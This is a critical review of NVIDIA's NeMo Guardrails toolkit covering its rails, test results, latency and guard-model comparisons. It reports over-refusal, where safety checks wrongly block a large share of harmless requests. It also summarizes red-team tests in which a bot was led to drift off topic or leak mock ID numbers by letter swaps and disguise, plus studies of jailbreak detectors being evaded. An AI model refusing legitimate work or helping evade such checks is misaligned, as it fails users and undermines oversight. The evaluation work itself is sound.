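# Criticisms and limits of NeMo Guardrails and Christopher Parisien's approach to rails

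## How the rails work and what their authors say they cannot do

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit from the chip maker NVIDIA for controlling what a chatbot or similar application accepts, says and does. These applications run on a language model, a program trained on text to generate replies. The toolkit works as a proxy between the user and the model. It reads messages in both directions and can block them, change them or send a fixed reply instead. Each such rule or check is called a guardrail, or rail. NVIDIA released the toolkit in April 2023, and *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) described its design that October. The software company Red Hat has partnered with NVIDIA to develop and support the toolkit, according to Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026).

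Christopher Parisien is one of the paper's five authors, all at NVIDIA. He is a senior manager of applied research there and has a doctorate in computational linguistics. He earlier helped build the first generation of mainstream chatbots, according to the University of Waterloo's *NVIDIA Lecture* (2025), the notice for his talk on the toolkit. The toolkit's design likewise owes more to the scripting of customer-service bots than to content moderation. The part that traces most directly to Parisien is the canonical form, a short standard phrase for what a message means, which he and his co-author Makesh Sreedhar had worked on a year before. He later co-wrote NVIDIA's method for assessing the risks of its most advanced models. These papers present their claims jointly and do not separate his opinions from those of his co-authors.

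### One message through the system

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot that should not discuss politics, and a customer asks it which party would be better for people with mortgages. An input check first screens the message for attacks and abuse. The question contains neither, so it goes on to the part of the toolkit that manages the conversation. That part handles it in three steps, each of which can involve a call to the language model.

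The first step names the customer's intent. The developer has written a canonical form for each expected intent, such as "ask about politics", with a few sample messages. The toolkit stores these samples in a searchable database and retrieves the ones most similar to the new message (five, in the prompt that Rebedea and colleagues print). It then sends the model a description of the bot, a sample conversation, the retrieved samples with their canonical forms, and the conversation so far. Following the pattern in the samples, the model writes a canonical form for the new message.

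The toolkit chooses what to do next using rules written in Colang, its own language, which mixes English with the syntax of the programming language Python. A rule, or flow, for this case takes two lines, `user ask about politics` and then `bot inform cannot answer`. If the canonical form matches the first line, ordinary program code selects the second as the next step without calling the model. If the developer has supplied a text for "inform cannot answer", the customer gets that text; if not, the model writes a reply to fit. An output check then runs on the reply before the customer sees it.

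A fully scripted refusal needs only one of the three possible model calls, judging by the sequence in *LLM Self-Check*, a page of NVIDIA's current toolkit documentation. Making all three calls adds delay and cost. Developers can merge them into one, though NVIDIA warns that quality may drop.

When no Colang rule matches, the toolkit retrieves the most similar flows and has the model generate the next step. Rebedea and colleagues present this as a strength, because a travel bot with a flow for booking bus tickets should produce a similar one for a customer who wants a flight. For the bank it is a weakness. The customer's question mixes politics with the bank's own business, so a model could plausibly label it "ask about mortgage rates". The politics rule would then never apply, even though every component had worked as designed. The rule is fixed and anyone can read it, but whether it takes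 effect depends on how a model interprets the message.

That reading can be fragile, and some of the earliest evidence comes from Parisien's own work. Older chatbot frameworks sort messages into a closed list of short labels such as "check_balance". Sreedhar and Parisien (2022), in *Prompt Learning for Domain Adaptation in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, replaced these with phrases such as "check balance in bank account", expecting that a language model could apply natural phrases to new cases. They trained only a short prefix to the prompt, leaving the language models unchanged, and tested on subjects held out of the training data.

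The approach worked when the new subject resembled an old one. After training that included flight and restaurant bookings, the largest model correctly identified 79% of intents for buses and 47% for hotels, and ten labelled samples from the new subject raised both figures to about 94%. On commands for household devices and media players, which resembled nothing in the training data, the same model got about 2% and 1% right without samples. The wording of labels also mattered. With the label "search tickets for flight one way", the largest model scored 21% on bus bookings because it had associated the word "ticket" with flights. Changing the label to "search for flights one way" raised the score to 79%.

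These models had at most five billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and the 2022 experiments trained a prefix, whereas the toolkit puts samples in the prompt. Current models very likely name intents much better. But a developer who writes a rule against politics still has to choose a good label and supply good samples, or the rule will miss some political messages.

### Checks that put a question to a model

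NVIDIA now calls the input and output checks in the 2023 paper self-check rails. Each check prompts a language model, often the one being guarded, to judge whether a text is acceptable and answer yes or no. The input check inserts the user's message into a prompt asking whether the instruction would make a language model break moderation policies and give answers it should not. The output check asks whether the bot's reply is legal, ethical and harmless. Because the input check's prompt contains the user's message, a message written to mislead the main model also reaches the model that should catch it.

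Two more rails use the same method to catch factual errors. One gives the model a source document and has it judge whether the document supports the reply. The other generates several answers to the same question and has the model check whether they agree, on the theory that invented facts will vary between answers. In the paper's example, if the answers disagree, the bot still gives its reply but adds a warning that it may be wrong.

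The code printed by Rebedea and colleagues turns a model's answer into a decision by converting it to lower case and searching for the letters "no" anywhere in it. It returns False if it finds them and True otherwise. This works when the model replies with a bare "yes" or "no". But if the output check gets the answer "Yes, nothing here is harmful", the toolkit blocks a good reply because "nothing" contains "no". If the answer is "unclear" or empty, the reply goes through because the answer doesn't contain "no". On the input side, "Yes, it tells the model to ignore its rules" registers as a "no" because of the letters inside "ignore".

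The printed input check has a second problem. The sample Colang rule treats True as "allowed" and withholds the bot's answer on False. For a harmless message, the checker should answer "no", which the code turns into False, so the rule would block the message. An attack would get a "yes" and pass. The software tested in the paper cannot have behaved this way, or the results would have been reversed. The listing most likely contains a mistake, so it is best not to copy the example as printed.

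The current version handles answers more cautiously. In both default prompts, "yes" now means that the toolkit should block the text, and an empty answer to either check also counts as unsafe. NVIDIA added guidance on empty answers for reasoning models, which can use up their output limit on working before they reach a verdict. The toolkit still interprets answers by keyword, however. NVIDIA's reference page for this code, *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers*, lists "safe" and "no" as signs of acceptable content and "unsafe" and "yes" as signs of unacceptable content.

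According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.24.0 lets a rail return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform a text. The release also fixed a fault that had remained in parts of the toolkit. Some content-safety checks counted as passed when the software could not parse the checker's answer, which is the wrong way for a safety device to fail.

Better parsing does not fix a poorly chosen prompt. NVIDIA offers a short input prompt that does not define "moderation policies" and a longer one, which it considers more robust, that lists what to block. The list includes any message that contains code and any request to share sensitive or personal information. Taken literally, it would stop a programmer from using a coding assistant and might stop the bank's customer from asking for an account balance. NVIDIA tells developers to use these prompts only as a starting point and to do their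 own evaluation and customization.

### The toolkit and the models it calls

Developers can send a check to a guard model instead of a general-purpose model. A guard model is a separate model trained to label messages as safe, unsafe, off-topic or an attack, such as Meta's Llama Guard. NVIDIA recommends switching to a guard model if the main model does not follow the self-check prompt reliably. A rail may not need a model at all, since Red Hat describes a rail "at its simplest" as any function that returns a yes or a no.

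This makes the toolkit different in kind from the guard models people compare it with. NVIDIA markets it as an "orchestration solution", meaning it arranges checks and acts on their results. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the parts it can call: Llama Guard and NVIDIA's own Aegis for harmful content, a separate detector for jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety limits), Microsoft's Presidio for checking outputs, and several outside tools for catching false statements. NVIDIA notes on the project's main page that, with no rails configured, the toolkit just forwards requests to the model. NeMo Guardrails therefore has no general detection rate. Any figure applies only to a particular set of rails, with particular prompts and a particular model, so a test report that names only "NeMo Guardrails" leaves out most of what a reader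 needs to know.

The balance between the parts has also shifted since 2023. The paper gave most of its space to conversation flows and sorted rails into two kinds: topical rails, which steer the dialogue, and execution rails, which run custom code, safety checks included. NVIDIA now lists five kinds:

- Input rails check or alter what the user sends.
- Dialog rails are the Colang machinery described above.
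- Retrieval rails filter passages that the application has fetched from documents.
- Execution rails cover only what goes into and comes out of the tools that a model uses.
- Output rails check or alter the reply.

A newer, optional engine uses guard models to check inputs and outputs, running the checks in parallel, and NVIDIA has extended it to every built-in check that does not depend on Colang. A developer who wants only a content filter can now leave out the conversation rules, which were the toolkit's original idea.

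### The authors' claims and their own caveats

Rebedea and colleagues contrast programmable rails with what they call embedded rails, the limits that a developer trains into the model. Developers usually train these limits by having people rate responses and adjusting the model towards the ones they prefer. Each new limit requires a large set of ratings, and people who later build on the model cannot easily change the result. The application developer writes programmable rails and applies them outside the model while it runs. The authors claim three advantages for these rails: they are user-defined, readable, and independent of the underlying model.

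The first of these holds up well. A bank can set up a rail against political talk in an afternoon, without training anything. Colang flows are readable, but self-check rails are much less so, because a developer can read the question and the verdict but not the reasons for the verdict. Independence needs the most qualification, since the same rails run on different models but don't work equally well on all of them. The paper assigns the moderation checks to "a powerful, well-aligned LLM", meaning a model with good embedded rails, so a self-check rail partly reuses the safety training that it supplements.

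The authors acknowledge this dependence, calling their approach "not a perfect solution" and advising developers not to rely on the toolkit alone where possible, above all for safety. They say programmable and embedded rails "should be used together", and they hoped to supplement pure prompting with specialized models for some checks. They make an exception for keeping a bot to its task and topic, where they consider the toolkit workable on its own because nobody can train a custom model for every possible task. By this reasoning, the bank could rely on Colang alone to keep its chatbot off politics, but not to stop it from helping a fraudster.

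They present the toolkit's example applications as demonstrations of how to build rails, "not as out-of-the-box safety features", and say developers should strengthen the examples and test the result thoroughly before real customers use it. At version 0.17.0, NVIDIA's project page, *NeMo Guardrails*, still labelled the toolkit a beta and recommended against production use. By version 0.21.0, NVIDIA had dropped that notice but still cautioned that the built-in rails "may or may not be suitable" for a given product.

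NVIDIA was less cautious in a technical post from around the launch, writing that safety guardrails "ensure that interactions with an LLM do not result in misinformation", which no rail in the 2023 paper could guarantee. But in the same post it called the toolkit "highly complementary" to safety training, so the advice to combine the two was there from the start and was not a later response to criticism.

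Parisien's later work also treats rails as one layer among several. In the risk assessment he wrote with Simkin, Pope and Leon Derczynski, they list the toolkit among measures that make a hazard less frequent, and they want safeguards at several points so that others still work if one fails. In a sample entry, blocking toxic prompts, limiting the rate of requests and watermarking the output together lower a disinformation risk from 49 to 5, on a scale that runs to 64. These scores illustrate how to fill in the form and do not come from a test.

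The same document has a stricter rule for the broad risk category, from one to five, that NVIDIA initially gives a model. Ordinary mitigations do not lower it. A team can lower a model from the top category by one level if it tests the model under well-defined conditions and then technically restricts it to those conditions, but Simkin and colleagues offer no such reduction for adding a filter.

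## NVIDIA's own measurements of protection, delay and cost

### The 2023 tests

Rebedea and colleagues tested each kind of rail separately, on language models that are now several generations old. The results show how much the same rail's performance can vary with the model it uses, but they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

To test the conversation rules, NVIDIA took a public set of messages from bank customers, wrote a canonical form for each of its 77 intents, and ran 231 of the messages. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produced exactly the right canonical form 77% of the time when the database held all the available samples, 65% with three samples per intent, and 50% with one. The newer GPT-3.5-turbo scored 38% because it tended to word canonical forms in its own way. Accepting the nearest match raised its score to 73%. In the best of these runs, the toolkit chose the wrong next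 step for about one message in six. Later models did better. NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance*, which includes tests up to March 2024, gives a best score of 94% for choosing the next step.

The moderation test used 200 prompts from two Anthropic datasets. Half were written by people to provoke bad answers and drawn from those with the highest harm rating, and half were ordinary requests for help. Without rails, text-davinci-003 declined 24% of the harmful prompts. The input check raised this to 87%, and both checks raised it to 97%. The input check alone also blocked 3% of the harmless requests, and both checks blocked 5%. GPT-3.5-turbo declined 93% of the harmful prompts without rails. With both checks it declined about 99%, and 2% of the harmless requests were blocked. The rails therefore raised the refusal rate for harmful prompts by 73 percentage points for text-davinci-003,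 which had weak safety training, and by about 6 for the better-trained GPT-3.5-turbo.

Whether the 6-point gain is worthwhile depends on the share of requests that are harmful, which was half in the test. If the bank's chatbot received 100,000 requests and only 100 were harmful, then by the GPT-3.5-turbo figures the model alone would stop 93 of the harmful requests, and adding the rails would raise that to 99. The rails would also refuse 2% of the 99,900 harmless requests, or about 2,000, which is roughly 330 for each extra harmful request stopped. If one request in ten were harmful, the ratio would be three to one. The extra harmful requests stopped would outnumber the false refusals only if more than a quarter of all requests were harmful. A bank might still accept 330 false refusals to prevent one serious fraud, but probably not to prevent one rude reply.

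The 2% figure is uncertain because it comes from two refusals among 100 prompts. At the 95% confidence level, the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 7%, which would mean between 240 and 7,000 false refusals in the example.

NVIDIA's later results suggest that the rate of false refusals can be far higher. In January 2024 NVIDIA ran the input check with its longer prompt on ToxicChat, a public set of 10,165 chatbot messages of which about 7% are harmful. The check caught 85% of the harmful messages, but only 16% of the messages it flagged were harmful. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 35% of the harmless messages, which would mean some 35,000 false refusals in the bank example. NVIDIA called this "overly defensive behavior" and said it would try other prompts. Llama Guard wrongly flagged under 2% of the harmless messages in the same test, but it missed more than half of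 the harmful ones.

NVIDIA tested the shorter prompt on different data. It let through at least 97% of helpful requests and blocked 70% to 80% of a random sample of Anthropic's harmful prompts, depending on the OpenAI model, compared with 99% in the paper. Part of the gap may be due to the sampling, since a random sample includes milder prompts than a selection of the most harmful ones.

The two rails against factual errors had weaker results and weaker tests. To test fact-checking, Rebedea and colleagues used a public set of questions with source passages and correct answers, and had text-davinci-003 rewrite answers so that the passages no longer supported them. Both OpenAI models classified about 80% of the cases correctly. In a later run on 200 answers, NVIDIA found that GPT-3.5-turbo detected 89% of the unsupported answers but accepted only 76% of the supported ones, so a bot that withheld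 every answer that failed the check would withhold about a quarter of the supported answers.

The hallucination rail compares several answers to the same question. NVIDIA tested it on only 20 questions, all with false premises, such as one asking for the founding date of an undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico. Text-davinci-003 recognized none of them as unanswerable, and the rail intercepted 70%. GPT-3.5-turbo handled 65% alone. With the rail it reached 95% according to the main text of the paper, but 90% according to the appendix and NVIDIA's documentation, a difference of one question. The test contained no answerable questions, so it didn't measure how often the rail would cast doubt on a correct answer.

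### What the original design cost

Rebedea and colleagues estimated that a reply under the conversation rules took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as a plain call to the model, because it requires three model calls. The long prompts add a little more. The three prompts can't be sent as one batch to save time, because each prompt after the first needs the answer to the previous one.

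Safety checks add to this count. An input self-check and an output self-check bring it to five calls, and a fact check makes six. If the hallucination rail compares three answers, it needs two calls to generate the extra answers and one to compare them, for a total of nine. A developer who turned on everything in the 2023 paper would have had a slow and expensive chatbot, although nine calls would cost less than nine times as much as one, since a yes or no is much shorter than a full reply.

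Some of that expense was avoidable even then. NVIDIA was already looking into merging the three calls, and it later tested this on the banking messages. Text-davinci-003 chose the right next step 81% of the time with a single call, compared with 83% for the default method. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model, scored 83% with a single call and 74% with the default method. Shorter prompts worked at least as well as long ones. NVIDIA still warns that merging the calls may reduce quality. These tests showed little sign of that, though the models were old and the messages were simple.

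Specialized models saved more time. The larger version of AlignScore, a model trained to judge whether a passage supports an answer, was right 88.5% of the time and took 46 milliseconds per fact. GPT-3.5-turbo was right 82.5% of the time and took 435 milliseconds. AlignScore's timing leaves out network delay, so the comparison somewhat overstates its speed advantage.

### The 2025 test of separate guard models

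By 2025 NVIDIA was recommending small guard models for safety checks. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* gives results for a chatbot that answers questions from company documents and uses Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, as its main model. NVIDIA assembled 215 interactions in-house, about a tenth of them with several turns, and specified the response it wanted for each. It then added checks one at a time. Throughput in the table is in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

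| Setup | Average latency (seconds) | 95th-percentile latency (seconds) | Throughput (tokens per second) | Violations detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrails | 0.91 | 0.97 | 112.9 | 75.0% |
| Content moderation | 1.29 | 1.38 | 101.2 | 83.0% |
| Plus jailbreak detection | 1.36 | 1.45 | 99.0 | 89.1% |
| Plus topic control | 1.44 | 1.66 | 98.7 | 98.9% |

With all the checks on, average latency rose by 58% and throughput fell by 13%. Most of the delay came from content moderation, which runs on both the user's message and the reply. Topic control added only 0.08 seconds and improved detection the most, by almost 10 points, but that gain would have been smaller on a test set with few off-topic questions.

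This 2025 setup is much cheaper than the 2023 design for two reasons. It has no conversation rules, and so no chain of calls, which means the main model only writes one reply. Smaller models with eight billion parameters, about a ninth of the main model's size, check the content and topic and return a short verdict. The 2025 setup can refuse an off-topic question but, unlike the 2023 design, it can't take a customer through a fixed sequence of steps.

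The 58% increase depends on how long the reply takes without rails. Half a second adds that much to a reply that takes 0.9 seconds, but about 5% to one that takes ten. In *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, the blogger zihaoliu expected an input check and an output check to triple the delay, but measured a median increase of 443 milliseconds. This is close to NVIDIA's half second, but it was 6.8% of the total and not statistically significant.

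NVIDIA's marketing figures for detection are harder to trace. Its product page advertises "up to 1.4X improvement in compliance rate" for half a second of latency, while a chart heading on the same page has "over 1.4X", with five guardrails. It has also advertised a 1.5-fold gain for five guardrails in parallel. The 2025 table shows a 1.32-fold gain from a starting rate of 75%, and a 1.4-fold gain from that rate is impossible because it would give 105%. The advertised figures must come from a test in which the unguarded model did worse, at no more than 71% for the 1.4-fold claim and 67% for the 1.5-fold claim. The note under the chart describes the hardware for customizing a Llama model, not the test, and appears to belong to a different product.

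The 2025 table is decent evidence that guard models add only about half a second of delay to a chatbot and catch things that a system prompt alone misses. It is much weaker evidence for a detection rate of 98.9%. NVIDIA wrote the policies, collected the test cases and supplied the guard models. A language model did the first round of grading. NVIDIA recommends running such a judge several times and having people check a subset of its verdicts, but does not name the judge or say how many verdicts people checked.

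The meaning of the last column is also unclear. NVIDIA defines the compliance rate as the share of all interactions that follow the rules, but then uses it interchangeably with the share of violations detected. The two shares differ if some of the 215 interactions were harmless. The unrounded figure for the unguarded chatbot, 75.01%, can't be a simple share of 215 cases or fewer, so it must be an average of some kind.

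The table's most important omission is the false-refusal rate. A chatbot that refused everything would detect 100% of violations, and the table would not distinguish it from a good one. NVIDIA's current advice is better on this point than its 2025 practice. In its *AI Runtime Security FAQ*, the company tells developers to test legitimate inputs as well as attacks, and says that no single latency, throughput or false-positive rate applies to every deployment.

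### Faster checks and what they give up

The most recent timings, from early 2026, measure the toolkit's own overhead. They come from *chore(iorails): Increase work queue concurrency and depth* (tgasser-nv, 2026), a code change to the toolkit that Parisien was among those asked to review. The test replaced the real models with simulated ones that always took the same time. The main model took 4 seconds and each of two content checks took half a second, so anything beyond 5 seconds was overhead. With 32 requests at once, the toolkit's standard engine added a median of 1,063 milliseconds, about as much as the two checks together, while the newer engine added 38. NVIDIA's 2025 post does not state how many requests its chatbot was handling at once, so its half-second result may not hold on a busy server.

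The newer engine reaches this speed by supporting fewer features. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, it runs 59 of the 78 built-in checks and cannot run conversation rules written in Colang, retrieval rails or a developer's own custom actions. If a configuration uses any of these, the toolkit by default falls back to the standard engine, and the 38-millisecond figure no longer applies.

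Both engines can run several checks in parallel, a feature NVIDIA introduced in version 0.15.0. The user then waits only as long as the slowest check takes, and the first check to block a message ends the process. Running checks in parallel doesn't reduce the cost of calling the models, and it causes problems when one check rewrites text that another is reading. For example, if one check masks account numbers while another sends the message to an outside service, the service may receive the original numbers. NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* advises running checks one after another in such cases, and the newer engine does so automatically.

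A related option starts writing the reply while the input check is still running. If the check takes half a second and the reply takes four, the check adds no delay. If the message turns out to be unsafe, the toolkit throws the reply away, which wastes some text. In the example in NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation*, only 2% of requests are unsafe, so the time saved is worth the waste. The option would be less worthwhile for a service under constant attack. It is experimental and does not work with streaming, where the user sees the reply as the model writes it.

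Waiting for the whole reply before checking it would defeat the purpose of streaming, so the toolkit checks the reply in pieces. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* gives a sample configuration in which each piece is 200 tokens, about 150 English words, and the check also sees the 50 tokens before it. Smaller pieces arrive sooner but make it easier to miss a violation that spans two of them. Larger pieces suit rails that need context, such as those against made-up facts. At 200 tokens per piece, a 1,000-token reply needs at least five output checks instead of one.

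The developer must also decide whether the user sees each piece before or after the check. NVIDIA's sample configuration shows it before. If the bank's chatbot began to reveal another customer's details, the check could stop the rest of the reply, but the user might already have read them. NVIDIA acknowledges this and leaves the application to deal with text already on the screen. Elsewhere in the same post, it writes that checking in pieces "ensures partial outputs don't expose unsafe content", which can be true only if the check comes first and catches the unsafe content. The FAQ now recommends checking first whenever a policy requires inspection before disclosure, though this loses some of the speed that streaming was meant to provide.

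## Outside tests and comparisons with Llama Guard and other guard models

### The first outside test

About a month after NVIDIA released the toolkit, the AI security company Robust Intelligence tried to break version 0.1.0. The company's *NeMo Guardrails Early Look* (2023) consists of sample conversations and gives no detection rates, so it shows that certain failures can happen but not how often.

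The testers began with NVIDIA's sample bot, which answers questions about a US jobs report and should decline everything else. The restriction generally held. But the jobs report mentions the health care sector, and testers who started with that topic eventually got the bot to answer questions about Quebec's health ministry, George W. Bush and the Franco-Prussian War. By the end of one chat, the rails rejected a question about the jobs report.

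For the second part, the testers invented a phone company with 50 plans and asked a bot to recommend plans from the list, using three setups. In the first, they adapted NVIDIA's topic rails and gave the bot the plans as a table. None of the plan details in its answer came from the table, probably because language models of the time read tables poorly. In the second, they rewrote the table as ordinary sentences. In the third, they used those sentences with NVIDIA's fact-checking rail, which should have compared each reply with the list.

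The third bot answered three questions almost perfectly, though it once offered 30 gigabytes a month and then recommended a plan that didn't match. On the fourth question, the fact-checking rail let through an invented plan 55, with 30 gigabytes for 69.99. No plan had that number or that much data, and every price on the list was lower.

According to Robust Intelligence, NVIDIA explained that the model had difficulty verifying many facts in a single query. That is plausible, and it is a reason not to use a language model for this check. A few lines of ordinary code could look up the plan number, and the toolkit accepts such code as a rail.

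The testers also gave a bot a made-up employee table, with one column standing in for social security numbers, and tried to stop it from revealing those numbers. NVIDIA supplied no rail for this, so the testers wrote their own. The first version searched replies for the column's name, the second also searched for the number format, and the third also used a language model. The testers defeated the first by having the bot swap the letter I for J in the column's name, after which it gave the number in full. They defeated the other two by having the bot disguise the number or give only part of it.

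Robust Intelligence concluded that rails are the wrong tool for protecting private data. A bot that follows instructions will also follow an instruction to disguise data, and a better model will do it more accurately. The company advised removing private data from whatever the bot can read, or keeping the bot away from the database. For example, a bank's ordinary login system could pass the chatbot only the current customer's account, so a missed check couldn't reveal another customer's balance. This argument remains more relevant than the tests because it doesn't depend on a particular version or model.

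The testers acknowledged that they were new to the product, that their rails might be imperfect, and that their question to the language model might be poorly worded. They also had a commercial interest, because Robust Intelligence sold a rival product, AI Firewall, and invited readers of both posts to request a demo. It advised its clients to avoid NVIDIA's software, according to the Financial Times' *Nvidia’s AI software tricked into leaking data* (2023). That headline makes the event sound worse than it was, since the data were fake and the testers had written the rail that failed. NVIDIA told Robust Intelligence that it had fixed one of the root causes. Jonathan Cohen, NVIDIA's vice-president of applied research, called the software a "starting point" and said NVIDIA had received no other reports of it misbehaving.

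### Can a model check itself?

A common objection to self-check rails is that a judge may share the blind spots of the model it judges. The invented phone plan is weak evidence for this. If the trouble was too many facts in one query, a different model might have failed too, and the testers did not try one. The test with employee numbers fits the objection even less well. In one exchange the bot correctly gave the last four digits of a number, but apparently the same model failed to recognize them when it acted as the judge.

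A model can recognize a request as harmful and still answer it. In NVIDIA's 2023 test, using text-davinci-003 to judge its own input raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 24% to 87%.

IBM researchers found a similar gain, but with a much larger rise in false alarms. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested an input check modelled on NVIDIA's, with extra instructions, on the open model Vicuna-13b. In the first collection of 11,387 prompts, Vicuna alone refused 64% of the malicious ones, and the check caught 85%. But their published scores imply that false alarms rose from about 5% of harmless prompts to 36%. In a second collection, from other sources, detection rose only from 46% to 52%, while false alarms rose from about 9% to more than 60%. The check therefore did worse than guessing on the second collection, because it flagged harmless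 prompts more often than malicious ones.

Vicuna is a weak model by current standards, and IBM makes a competing guard model, Granite Guardian, which caught over 90% of malicious prompts in both collections with far fewer false alarms. Still, the Vicuna result fits the 35% false-alarm rate that NVIDIA itself found with its longer prompt. The blogger zihaoliu noticed that false alarms can occur when a model with low confidence marks a message unsafe as a precaution and the system treats that guess as definite.

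For harmful requests, excessive caution seems to be a bigger problem with self-checking than shared blind spots. Shared blind spots are a stronger objection for factual errors, because a model that doesn't know the right answer is unlikely to know it as a judge. They are also a stronger objection for prompts written to mislead a model, because the judge reads the same text.

### Attempts to get past the checks

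Guard models look weaker in studies of deliberate attacks than in tests with ordinary harmful prompts. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025), a study from the security company Mindgard and Lancaster University, found that attackers could often evade all six detectors tested. NVIDIA's jailbreak detector missed 73% of altered jailbreaks in one set of tests and 65% in another. According to *DecipherGuard* (2025), the success rates of Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation tool drop by 24% to 37% when harmful prompts are presented as jailbreaks. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) found that a model may respond safely to a harmful request in one format and unsafely to the same request in another.

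The Mindgard and Lancaster study tested one of NVIDIA's components, not a full set of rails. It counted an attack as successful whenever the detector labelled it harmless, whether or not the main model then gave a harmful answer. These two outcomes can differ widely in frequency. In the tests for *SoK* (2025), Llama Guard let through about 70% of jailbreak attempts when it checked only the input, but only about 23% succeeded, because the main model, Llama 3, resisted most of those that got through.

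### What the guard models learn to flag

NeMo Guardrails can call Llama Guard as a component, so the fair comparison is between Llama Guard and NVIDIA's own guard models. NVIDIA offers these with the toolkit for content safety, topic control and jailbreak detection. Its content-safety models work much like Llama Guard. In both cases, the developer fine-tunes a general language model on labelled examples to classify a message or reply as "safe" or "unsafe" and, if needed, give the type of harm.

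Meta established this approach with *Llama Guard* (2023), a model tuned to check both user and model messages against a written list of hazards. In NVIDIA's January 2024 test, the early version flagged little content. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and covers 14 categories of harm.

NVIDIA's guard models use a longer list of risks, with 12 main categories and nine narrower ones. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and Sreedhar, 2025) describes the data behind this list, 34,248 examples of people interacting with language models. (Sreedhar worked with Parisien on canonical forms.) People did part of the labelling, and a "jury" of several language models judged whether the replies were safe. The researchers also mixed in examples of staying on topic. NVIDIA's eight-billion-parameter guard model for this list is built on Meta's Llama 3.1, so the two companies' products are partly related.

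The 2026 releases are smaller and are built on Google's four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Nemotron 3 Content Safety accepts text and images, covers 23 categories and supports 12 languages. NVIDIA reports about 84% accuracy on a set of multilingual tests with images. Version 3.5, released in June, adds a mode that lets developers supply their own policy.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) reports accuracy of 85% to 86% for user prompts on three public English tests, and 85% to 95% for replies. Results on images vary more, from 89% on one test to 55% on another. Multilingual results are also uneven, with F1 scores from 0.71 to 0.97. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that are right. NVIDIA's human writers wrote prompts only in English, and the other languages came from Google Translate, so the model may do worse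 on slang or mixed languages than on translated text.

NVIDIA estimates false refusals with three general-purpose image tests, which it assumes contain only safe content. The model wrongly flagged 3%, 6% and 0.1% of these easy cases. XSTest, one of the three English tests, is harder, with 250 safe requests that contain alarming words and 200 unsafe ones. If NVIDIA used the full set, its published scores imply that the model flagged between 17% and 28% of the safe requests. A bank's fraud department, whose customers regularly write about theft and stolen cards, should expect a false refusal rate between those on the image tests and the rate on XSTest.

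The custom-policy mode suits a bank better in principle, because the bank can define what counts as a violation. The model can also reason in writing before giving a verdict, but this doesn't reliably help. On one test, reasoning raised the score for tax rules from 0.86 to 0.89, lowered the score for general safety from 0.91 to 0.86, and made almost no difference for finance.

Reasoning also takes time. NVIDIA's sample code allows up to 500 tokens for a reasoned verdict and 100 for a plain one. NVIDIA says Nemotron 3 Content Safety is fast enough to check live traffic, but its launch post doesn't give the latency in milliseconds. The 2026 models are a third the size of Llama Guard 4, so they should be faster on the same hardware when they return only a verdict, though size is only a rough guide to speed.

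### How the ranking depends on what counts as unsafe

The most detailed independent comparison comes from the AI company Domyn. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran 14 guard models on 79,331 English texts and ranked them by the share of unsafe texts caught. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the paper's published scores.

| Guard model | Parameters | Unsafe texts caught | Safe texts wrongly flagged | Rank |
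|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard (Alibaba), "controversial" counted as unsafe | 4 billion | 84% | 46% | 1 |
| Nemotron Safety (NVIDIA) | 8 billion | 77% | 31% | 2 |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 8 billion | 69% | 25% | 5 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 12 billion | 33% | 11% | 12 |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 4 billion | 47% | 7% | 10 |

(The paper's charts of errors imply higher false-alarm rates for NVIDIA's and Meta's models, 39% and 27%, but these don't fit the accuracy it gives for them.)

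Qwen Guard appears twice because it has a third label, "controversial", for borderline content. Harsh and colleagues counted that label as unsafe, and Qwen Guard came first. Had they counted it as safe, Qwen Guard would have dropped to tenth place and NVIDIA's model would have come first. NVIDIA's model already leads on overall accuracy and F1. It also caught all 154 prompts from one of the four datasets, while Qwen Guard caught only 55% of them.

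The labels matter even more than the choice of measure. About 85% of the texts come from one dataset, in which an automated scorer rated each text for toxicity, and Harsh and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as unsafe. At that threshold, 75% of the texts that NVIDIA's model flagged were unsafe. With the same verdicts from the model, the figure would be 98.5% at a threshold of 0.3 and 38% at 0.7. Most of the model's "false alarms" were texts that the scorer rated as mildly toxic, so the 31% in the table is a poor estimate of how often the model would refuse a bank's customers.

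Llama Guard's low rank may also be partly due to a narrower definition of unsafe text. It caught over 80% of the texts about violence and suicide, but only 19% of harassment and 12% of profanity. Meta probably did not train it to treat swearing as a hazard, whereas NVIDIA's list names both profanity and harassment. Harsh and colleagues suggest instead that Llama Guard relies on matching keywords, but that seems unlikely, since profanity is the category that keywords find most easily. A narrower definition can't explain the whole result, though, because Qwen Guard caught more unsafe texts than Llama Guard and raised fewer false alarms when "controversial" was counted as safe.

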